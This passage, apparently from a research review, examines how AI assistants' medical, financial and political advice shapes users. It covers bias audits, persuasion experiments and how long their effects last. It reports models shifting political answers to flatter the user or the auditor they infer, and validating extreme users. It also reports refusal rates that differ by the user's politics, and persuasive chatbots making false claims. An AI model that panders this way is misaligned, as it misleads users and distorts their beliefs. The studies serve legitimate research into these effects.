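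The way a patient writes can affect an AI's medical advice more than the patient's stated identity. When Gourabathina and colleagues made patients' descriptions more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, a much larger drop than when they changed or removed the patient's gender. A rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over changes in tone and gender, accuracy on these cases still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and by 14.2 for a version of DeepSeek-R1, while the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. People of different ages, backgrounds and levels of education write differently, so a model that reacts to tone may treat groups differently even if nobody mentions a group. In financial advice, Choukhmane and colleagues found that most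 of the gap between men and women came from how they wrote their questions.

### What people do with the advice

The tests above gave models tidy descriptions and examined their answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested people using the models. In a randomized trial in 2024, 1,298 British adults each imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name the conditions they suspected and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

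When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as these people did, and named a relevant condition more often.

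Useful information disappeared between the user and the model, and again between the model's answer and the user's decision. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Across the whole trial, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one, so about half of the people who saw a relevant condition must have left it out. The models often mentioned wrong conditions too, and users were not good at telling which to keep.

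A leaning can disappear in the same ways. The trial is a rough check on this, because a cautious model should have made its users more cautious than the control group. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care, but the difference was not statistically significant, and all the groups tended to underestimate how serious their condition was.

But leanings and good advice may not disappear at the same rate. "See a doctor today" is easier to remember than one correct diagnosis in a list of several. The trial can't show whether this happens, because participants did not record what they thought before consulting the model, so their uptake of its advice can't be calculated. They were also only imagining that they had the symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe them more fully or follow advice more readily, and Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that patients act on AI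 medical advice whether or not it is good.

Researchers can't easily replace the participants with simulated ones. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it did better than people and its results varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong about what to do. Newer assistants may be better at drawing out missing details, but a higher score on medical questions would not prove it, because in this trial such scores poorly predicted how well people did with a model's help.

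There is least evidence on how advice affects patients' lasting beliefs. A person who hears several times that a headache needs a scan may come to expect one, and may press a doctor for it years later. Bean and colleagues' trial ended once participants had made their choices, and the studies of models' recommendations involved no patients. Cutler and colleagues asked patients about their preferences but could not link those patients to their own doctors, so even the research on human advice does not show how far doctors shape what patients want.

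### When uniform advice helps

Evidence can settle many medical questions, unlike most political ones. The guidelines on defibrillators for severe heart failure were clear, but cardiologists disagreed, so whether a patient would get a harmful operation depended on which doctor they saw. If all of these doctors or their patients had consulted an assistant that followed the guidelines, treatment would have become more uniform and better on average.

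Mistaken advice is harder to detect when everyone follows it. Cutler and colleagues found that more intensive treatment did not improve survival by comparing regions that treated similar patients differently. They could not have made this comparison if every region had followed the same mistaken advice. Similarly, the neglect of lifestyle advice that Avnat and colleagues found would be harder to notice if all doctors relied on models that shared it.

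Other medical questions depend partly on values. Yamin and colleagues point out that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different thresholds for emergency care. Preferences near the end of life differ even more. In Cutler and colleagues' survey, 48% of patients said that if they felt bad all the time, they would want drugs to feel better even if the drugs might shorten their lives. An assistant that recommended the same choice to everyone would go against the wishes of about half of these patients.

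## Political guidance: the model's own leaning and its adaptation to the user

Voters disagree about values as well as facts, so an auditor can seldom show that a model's political answer is wrong. Most audits instead measure which side the answer favors, and by that measure nearly every leading model leans left. But models also change their answers to fit the user's views or identity, which is called *accommodation* or, often, sycophancy. A model that leans the same way for everyone and one that agrees with everyone can get the same average score in an audit, yet they affect a divided public very differently.

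### How auditors place a model on the political scale

The simplest way to measure a model's political leaning is to give it a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz, asks whether the respondent agrees with 62 statements and converts the answers into a political position. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) counted 36 right-wing statements and only 20 left-wing ones. A model that tended to agree with whatever it read would therefore score slightly right of center. Models usually score left of center anyway, which makes the evidence of a left-wing leaning more convincing.

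Researchers can use opinion polls to compare a model's answers with those of real voters. Suppose a poll question about public spending offers three choices: cut it, keep it or raise it. Democrats split 20%, 30% and 50%, Republicans split 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model picks "raise". To match the model, 20% of Democrats would have to move two steps and 30% one step, an average of 0.7 steps. Republicans would have to move 1.5 steps on average, so the model is closer to Democrats on this question. Researchers call this average the Wasserstein distance.

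The choice of test affects which political leaning a model shows. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that proprietary models scored as more culturally progressive than models with public weights. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, notes that 25 of the 26 models in that study landed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass. Timoneda also cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

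Questionnaires also force a choice that few users would ask for. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant*, had 24 models write answers on 30 political topics and showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments of slant. Readers, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. One answer, from an Alibaba model, called for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. The study also found that a small change to the prompt could make answers more neutral. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. They rated xAI's models second furthest left, and Google's and DeepSeek's as close to neutral.

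Ratings by the public measure what users notice, which a questionnaire can't. But readers might see a slant in an accurate answer or overlook one they share. The researchers mostly chose topics that facts alone can't settle, which reduces the first problem.

### Results for the models of 2026

The Washington Post put questions from that study to six newer models. A reporter sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Gab's Arya in 50%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93%, and was the only model to offer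 an argument for conquering foreign territory.

OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect ordinary use. The Post had limited each answer to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second argument. The limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers, since Gemini usually included both sides. The results were fairly stable when the Post asked each question five times.

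The ranking of companies is less stable. The public judged DeepSeek neutral in the earlier study, yet it ranked second for one-sided answers here. Its model had changed, but so had the length of the answers and the people judging them.

### Voting advice in Japan

Some users just ask which party to vote for. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested how models answer this question in the week before Japan's general election on February 8, 2026. They sent 36,300 prompts from invented voters to GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, all with web search. In each prompt, they gave the voter's gender and region, usually added an opinion on one issue, and asked the model to pick one of eleven parties.

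When the voter stated no opinion, GPT-4o Mini and both Groks recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) 41% to 50% of the time, and the other two models refused more than half of these requests, so the models did not consistently lean left. A single stated opinion changed the advice substantially. Support for amending the constitution raised the chance of an LDP recommendation by 50 to 68 percentage points, and opposition raised the chance of a Communist Party recommendation by 37 to 98 points. Being a woman instead of a man lowered the LDP's chances by at most 7 points.

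A voter who states an opinion presumably wants a party that shares it, so recommending different parties to left-wing and right-wing voters is good service. The models' own leaning shows in which left-wing party they chose. Two smaller parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, hold equally left-wing positions on the constitution and nuclear power, but all five models favored the Communists. In March, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern. The models thus steered many left-wing voters toward a single party, and the leanings of different companies' models were again correlated.

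Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the pages the models found. Major Japanese newspapers try to block AI companies' web crawlers, while the Communist Party publishes a newspaper on its open website, and models often classified that newspaper as independent journalism. Party websites, mostly the Communists', were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. But the open website is probably only part of the explanation, because both Grok models, whose recommendations of the Communists rose the most, cited national newspapers more than any other type of source.

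GPT-5 Mini also refused voters with right-leaning opinions more often than those with left-leaning ones (21% versus 16%). For right-leaning opinions on foreign workers, the refusal rate was 38%.

### Who the model presumes is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel examined whether a model's apparent politics depend on who seems to be asking. In April 2026, they gave the Political Compass Test, 1,540 Pew poll questions and a Pew quiz to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. All six models leaned left on all three tests. They then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 most partisan poll questions, adding a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In total, they collected 30,990 responses.

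| Who is asking | Share of the 500 poll questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of "not stated" |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction cut the share by 28 to 62 percentage points across the six models and moved all of them to the Republican side on these questions. On the Political Compass, five of the six crossed the midpoint, while GPT-4o moved only from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the models shifted on average about eight times as far toward the conservative as toward the progressive. This may be partly because models already close to Democrats had little room to move further left.

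These results make an ordinary audit harder to interpret, because a model may infer who is asking even when the question comes with no introduction. When the researchers asked the models who was probably asking, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a self-described progressive and 19% for a conservative. If models adjust to the person they infer, an audit score reflects both the model's own leaning and its adjustment to an academic it presumes is left-leaning.

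It is unclear how much of the score comes from that presumption. The researchers also presented the asker as a student doing homework, an "ordinary American" and a retiree filling in a mailed survey. The student got the same answers as the unidentified asker. The other two got answers slightly further right, by less than a tenth of the shift for a conservative. If the models leaned left mainly to suit an academic, presenting the asker as a retiree should have changed the answers more, unless the models predicted that retirees also want Democratic answers. A model may also give its own answer when asked what someone else wants to hear.

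The introduction is also ambiguous, since a model could take it as a request to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this explains everything, partly because the models furthest left by default moved furthest right. But the study covered only six models, and a model that starts further left has to move further to reach the same position. The safest conclusion is that the leaning models show with unidentified users is real, but is a poor guide to the answers a self-declared conservative will get.

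Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, found much the same with 21 models and 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. With no information about the user, every model except Grok 4.1 Fast favored the left-wing statements, some only barely. When the system prompt described the user as left-wing or right-wing, every model's answers shifted toward that user's side, and most shifted further for the right-wing user. Larger models were no more or less adaptable than smaller ones. Answers changed most on the economy and security. They changed least on corruption and democratic institutions, perhaps because developers train models more strictly on those topics.

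The researchers warn that the wording of the right-wing statements may have made models less willing to endorse them by default. That would exaggerate both the initial leaning and the later shift to the right.

### Conversations in place of questionnaires

In a preregistered study, Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user's views came out gradually, because people rarely state their party and then ask for a multiple-choice answer. The user chatted about a topic, asked a direct question and pressed twice for a clear answer. Only the topic and the user's views varied. Two language models scored the answers, counting a reply as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing either.

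The six systems behaved very differently on whether abortion should be legal. The scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and there were five kinds of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

| System | Answers refused | Points moved toward the user per step | Who was more likely to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | Liberals, slightly |
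| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | Liberals, slightly |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | Liberals, slightly |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | No overall difference |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | Strong conservatives |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | – | Nobody |

Only GPT-5.5 usually gave a view, and its answers shifted toward the user's politics on both sides. They averaged 8.4 for strong liberals, 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing and 4.8 for strong conservatives. Claude gave a view in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3% of those to everyone else, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's aim of even-handedness. Grok rarely gave a view, and when it did, its answers averaged about 4 for strong liberals and almost 0 for strong conservatives. For every system except GPT-5.5, the measured shifts come from a small minority of answers and might have been quite different if the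 systems had answered everyone.

The refusals came from training or rules, not from an inability to adapt. When the user talked about pineapple on pizza, all six systems moved strongly toward the user's taste. On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave skeptics almost exactly the same answer they gave everyone else. Grok was the main exception, scoring 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it knew nothing about the user, but 6.8 with strong skeptics. Every system condemned Nazism, even to a sympathizer.

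A system could lean toward the user's politics earlier in a conversation even if it refused at the end. In reply to the user's last statement before the question, DeepSeek averaged 2.9 with strong conservatives and 6.9 with strong liberals. A user could feel that DeepSeek agreed with them even though it then declined to take a side.

*AI Pandering* (2026) reports much more accommodation. Language models played users with different politics and, without stating their ideology, discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also varied the news sources they recommended and their confidence in the same facts from user to user. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views, and the chatbots sometimes encouraged them to act on those views.

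### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how models were allowed to answer. In the Brazilian study, models had to rate each statement on a five-point scale, and Gemma 3 27B was among the most adaptable. In Timoneda's study, models could answer freely, and its successor, Gemma 4 31B, refused all 900 of the users' abortion questions. Google may have changed the model, but a forced rating would also hide any tendency to decline. It shows which way a model would lean if it had to answer, so conversations are needed to see how often it answers.

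Researchers also count neutrality differently. Gemini's balanced answers made it the most neutral model in the Post's test, but many of those answers would count as refusals under Timoneda's rules. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers in the Post's test, yet it never gave a view on abortion to users who had revealed nothing about themselves. The Post covered more topics and counted any argument a model presented, whether or not the model endorsed it.

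How a model adapts also depends on how users reveal their politics. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates stated opinions from bare labels such as a party. To respond to a label, a model must guess what people with that label think, so its answer may reflect a stereotype. This may partly explain why Törnberg and Schimmel, who used party labels, found accommodation so lopsided. In Timoneda's study, users stated opinions instead, and GPT-5.5 moved by similar amounts toward strong liberals (1.6 points) and strong conservatives (2.0 points).

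The conflict over settled facts is harder to resolve. Timoneda found that answers on vaccine safety, like those on climate change, mostly stayed the same, whereas *AI Pandering* found that models accommodated users on vaccines too. Timoneda scored a model's final position, while *AI Pandering* also measured validation and expressed confidence. A chatbot could keep saying that vaccines are safe while sounding less sure to a skeptic. Simulated users can also argue back in ways that a fixed script doesn't.

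### Whether users move together or apart

A fixed leaning gives everyone the same advice and so pulls users together, while accommodation weakens that pull. Let *a* be the share of the distance from the model's own position to the user's that the model covers when it answers:

advice = model's position + a × (user's view − model's position)

If every user has the same uptake, *w*, the distance between two users changes as follows:

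new distance = old distance × (1 − w × (1 − a))

Suppose two users stand at 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale, the model's own position is 6, and *w* is 0.4.

| Accommodation (a) | Advice to the user at 2 | Advice to the user at 8 | Distance between users afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| 1 (full) | 2 | 8 | 6.0 |
| 1.25 (overshoots) | 1 | 8.5 | 6.6 |

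Accommodation alone therefore doesn't drive people apart, because full accommodation leaves the two users where they started. They move apart only if the model gives them views more extreme than their own. If strong liberals and strong conservatives on abortion stand at 10 and 0, GPT-5.5's answers imply an *a* of about 0.36, which would still bring them closer together. The answers DeepSeek did give imply an *a* of about 0.81, which would hardly move them. The formula covers only positions, so it doesn't account for a user who keeps the same view but becomes more certain of it.

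This also helps reconcile *AI Pandering* with a more optimistic analysis in the Financial Times. Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that all the leading chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions. Grok steered conversations toward the center-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the center-left. A chatbot's answers can shift toward an extreme user's views and still be more moderate than those views.

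The Financial Times analysis, however, assumed the chatbots' effect on people's views rather than measuring it. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, the analysis had chatbots discuss 61 topics from an American election survey with simulated users, half of whom had a political persona. UnHerd (2026) reports that Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new view as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's, which assumes a *w* of 0.2 for everyone. Under that assumption, any advice more moderate than the user's view makes the user more moderate by arithmetic. UnHerd also objects that the experiment cited for the 20% figure tested models instructed to persuade. The analysis is therefore better evidence of the direction of the advice than of its effect on the public.

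### When the assistant remembers the user

An assistant with a memory can have information about a user's politics before the user asks anything. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT can also draw on the user's standing instructions, and that users may not realize such details affect later answers. Some personalization is deliberate, though. Schaul reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would make the default as neutral as possible, but that the solution was to let users personalize it.

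*PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory, counts it as a failure when a stored belief or political stance changes an answer that should be neutral and factual. By that standard, an assistant that remembers a user is conservative should not explain how inflation works any differently, though it might reasonably suggest a different party.

Knowing about a user doesn't always make a model more agreeable. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared nine models with and without personal information about the user. On difficult academic questions, eight of the nine were no more likely to agree with a user's wrong answer when they had that information. On another set of questions, Mistral Small 3.2 agreed with wrong answers 57% of the time with the information and 68% without it. The wrong answer the user stated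 in the conversation misled the models. Personalization did make models more emotionally validating on open-ended questions, which may resemble political conversations more than academic tests do.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used real people's conversation histories and found that this context often made models more sycophantic. In its political test, models explained ten topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes, with and without a user's history, and that user rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. This is more realistic than giving the model a one-line label of the user's politics, because the model has to infer them from conversations that may be about something else.

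AI systems seem to work out a user's politics easily. In Timoneda's conversations, they could tell conservatives from liberals after a few messages about one topic. But when users who had discussed abortion then asked about gun control, only Grok adapted its answers to the politics they had revealed. The other systems either didn't use what they had inferred or refused to take a side.

The evidence doesn't yet show whether a model's own leaning or its adaptation to the user matters more once it remembers the user. Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots steered simulated committed partisans toward moderate views even when the chatbots knew their politics, which suggests that a model's leaning can persist. But a short persona is a poor substitute for months of stored conversations. A direct test would compare the advice the same people get with memory on and off, and follow their views long enough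 to see whether liberals and conservatives move closer together.

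## How much of a leaning users take over

Burn-Murdoch assumed that users' uptake of a chatbot's political views was one fifth. Experiments can measure uptake, but most test chatbots instructed to persuade, and people seldom use an assistant that way. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined real conversations on political subjects and found that 89.5% of users' messages sought information, asked for help with writing or involved processing a document. The experiments closest to ordinary use are therefore those in which people looked something up using a model that had only the leaning its developer left in it.

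### Leanings that came with the model

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about two events: a 1919 general strike in Seattle, and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries and others read summaries by GPT-4o. All the summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of the Wikipedia summaries averaged 3.47, and readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57.

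That difference is about 0.14 standard deviations. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the GPT-4o reader would be the more liberal of the two about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries had no effect. The difference was statistically significant across all readers, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. This could be because small effects are hard to detect in small groups. But in a further analysis, the researchers also found moderate evidence of no effect within each group, which makes the overall result look fragile.

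The study also included summaries that GPT-4o wrote from a deliberately liberal or conservative viewpoint. The liberal ones shifted opinions by 0.21 points, about twice the effect of the model's ordinary leaning. The conservative ones shifted opinions by 0.11 points in the other direction, mostly among readers who were already conservative. All these shifts are relative to Wikipedia, which may have its own slant.

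A conversation gives a leaning more chances to come up than a single summary does. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 people recruited through Prolific whether they supported four policies, each on a different topic. For each question, the researchers randomly chose whether the respondent first had to talk with a chatbot for at least three minutes. The chatbot was not instructed to persuade. About two-thirds of respondents' messages asked for information, and only 3.5% asked for the chatbot's own position. Respondents who had used the chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model. The effect was largest for policing (8 points) and immigration (7 points).

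If half of the respondents would have agreed with the model anyway, a rise of 5 points means that about one in ten of the others changed sides. A typical assistant would probably change fewer minds, because the researchers chose a model with extreme views for each topic. The control group spent only about 16 seconds on a question, while people with a chatbot spent almost four minutes. Some people may have changed their answers just because they had longer to think, but this would explain the result only if thinking longer tended to move people toward the model's side.

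Aldahoul and colleagues also found that one model can lean strongly left on some topics and strongly right on others. Mistral Nemo, for example, was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on guns and policing. Such a model could push users in opposite directions on different questions, yet an audit that averaged over topics would show little leaning.

Chatbots also accommodate users by default. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a chatbot without special instructions on 30 decisions. Its first replies contained more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it in 24 of them, and more against it in only 2. It flattered the user in 29. Even so, the chatbot made decisions less extreme on average. Perhaps people had already thought of most of the arguments for their own side, so that even one objection in an agreeable answer was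 new to them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a similar asymmetry from an experiment with 1,968 people, which tested whether GPT-4 could strengthen or weaken political attitudes.

### Leanings that researchers installed

A small default leaning is hard to study because telling its effect from chance requires thousands of participants. Researchers therefore often give a model a leaning of known direction and strength. The results show how far such a leaning can move people in a given situation, but a milder one would move them less.

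In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested writing, one of the most common uses of AI, in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote a short essay in a program that suggested how to continue. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words that favored standardized testing in schools, which writers could accept by pressing the tab key. In a survey afterwards, these writers were nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who had written without help.

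The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of writers who did not accept any suggestions. A third group, who read the same arguments as a list before writing, shifted their attitudes less, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect. Writers may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had just written, or the suggestions may have kept them thinking about one side of the question as they wrote. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

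The second experiment used GPT-4 and measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified food, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. Writers' attitudes moved in the direction of the suggestions, while the control group's did not. Most writers described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced and denied that they had been influenced.

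An AI advisor's leaning can also affect users through what it emphasizes, even without one-sided arguments. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people used a chatbot to help them decide whether to change the American defense budget. Two versions of the chatbot framed the issue in terms of particular values, and people who used them made significantly different choices from those who used a neutral version.

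### Following advice about money

Greubel and colleagues' experiment with two index funds is the clearest case of advice that could help or harm. The table shows the share of participants who chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Advisor promoted the better fund | Advisor promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as a bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
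| Professional financial advisors | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Lay people paid to advise | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. When the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund, an estimated 65% or so of those who would otherwise have chosen the worse one switched. When it promoted the worse fund, about 46% of those who would have chosen the better one switched. Good advice was therefore more likely to change a participant's choice, possibly because some participants checked the fees for themselves.

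The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than the lay advisors. Its advantage over the professionals is less certain, because only 200 participants received professional advice, and the difference when both promoted the worse fund could easily be due to chance. The number of messages, the types of argument and the style of language didn't explain the chatbot's success. Participants sent about as many messages to human advisors as to the chatbot, most often just one. When Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, the ratings accounted for much of the gap, but this mostly means that the model could recognize persuasive advice, without explaining what made it persuasive.

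Real customers do not always prefer a machine's advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks. Customers visiting a branch received money to invest in personal loans, made an initial decision, received advice and then decided again. The advice came from a machine-learning model built for this task, not a chatbot. Customers followed it more closely when a banker had the final say on what to recommend, especially for riskier loans. They followed the advice about as closely when the bank did not mention AI. A second experiment, held online, suggested that a human's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice rather than convincing them that it was better.

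By contrast, Merkle (2025), cited by Greubel and colleagues, found that people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. The results may differ because customers in a bank branch probably trust its staff more than participants in an experiment trust a stranger.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, partly so that someone can catch their mistakes. In the German study, oversight did not reduce the quality of the advice, and customers earned more because they followed it more closely. But if a banker approves advice without noticing a leaning in it, the banker's involvement could make customers more likely to adopt that leaning.

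Uptake also depends on how much people know or care about the question. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time. That is less often than in the fund experiment, where the chatbot could argue for its answer, but more often than the roughly one in ten for political questions, on which most people already have opinions.

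### Models with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest political experiments. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues. Their agreement with that position rose by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. If a typical participant started near 50 and the model argued for 100, this is an uptake of about 0.19. The one-fifth that Burn-Murdoch assumed therefore seems about right for a chatbot that is trying to persuade, but probably too high for one that is answering a question.

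Votes are harder to shift than views on policy. In a separate study by Lin and colleagues (2025), chatbots argued for a candidate in an American, Canadian or Polish election. About six minutes with a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). According to The Spokesman-Review, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

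The British experiments also tested what makes a model persuasive. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, increasing persuasion by 27% compared with just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Personalizing the arguments with information about the user added less than 1 point, which suggests that an assistant's memory affects which side its answers take more than how convincing they are.

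Newer models are more persuasive than most professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 with several groups of people. The models were 4.6 points more persuasive than champion debaters, who had prepared for hours and could earn cash prizes, and 5.9 points more persuasive than professional fundraisers. In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked with a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

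The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect dishonesty when more claims were false.

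This is also a concern in ordinary use, because assistants tend to give long, factual answers even when no one has told them to persuade. Users who can't detect false claims are also unlikely to notice when an answer includes only the facts that favor one side.

### How long the change lasts

Most experiments measure opinions within minutes of the conversation. The few that contacted people again found that much of the effect had disappeared. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot that argued for immigration with a video of a human advocate. It found no clear difference, either immediately or five weeks later.

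| Study | Persuader | Time until follow-up | Share of the initial effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* | Human advocate on video | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Six models, including GPT-5.4 | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5% (not distinguishable from zero) |

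In the longest follow-up, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect is small, but it came from a single conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. It is also good evidence that some people really changed their minds, since someone only trying to please the researchers would have little reason to give the same answer months later. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked with the model no longer donated detectably more than the control group.

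Together, the studies suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If it had kept losing 60% of its size every month, only 1% would have remained after five months. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

The long-term effect of an assistant depends more on repeated use, which these experiments did not test. If one conversation a month moved a user by 1 point, the effects added up, and 40% of the total survived until the next conversation, the user's opinion would level off about 1.7 points from where it started. If 80% survived, it would level off at 5 points. People might also stop responding to arguments they have already heard, which would make the total smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the main questions for future research.

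### Why some warnings work and others don't

In their second autocomplete experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warning people that the model was biased, both before they wrote and immediately afterwards. *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), a Cornell University press release, reports that neither approach reduced the shift in attitudes. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

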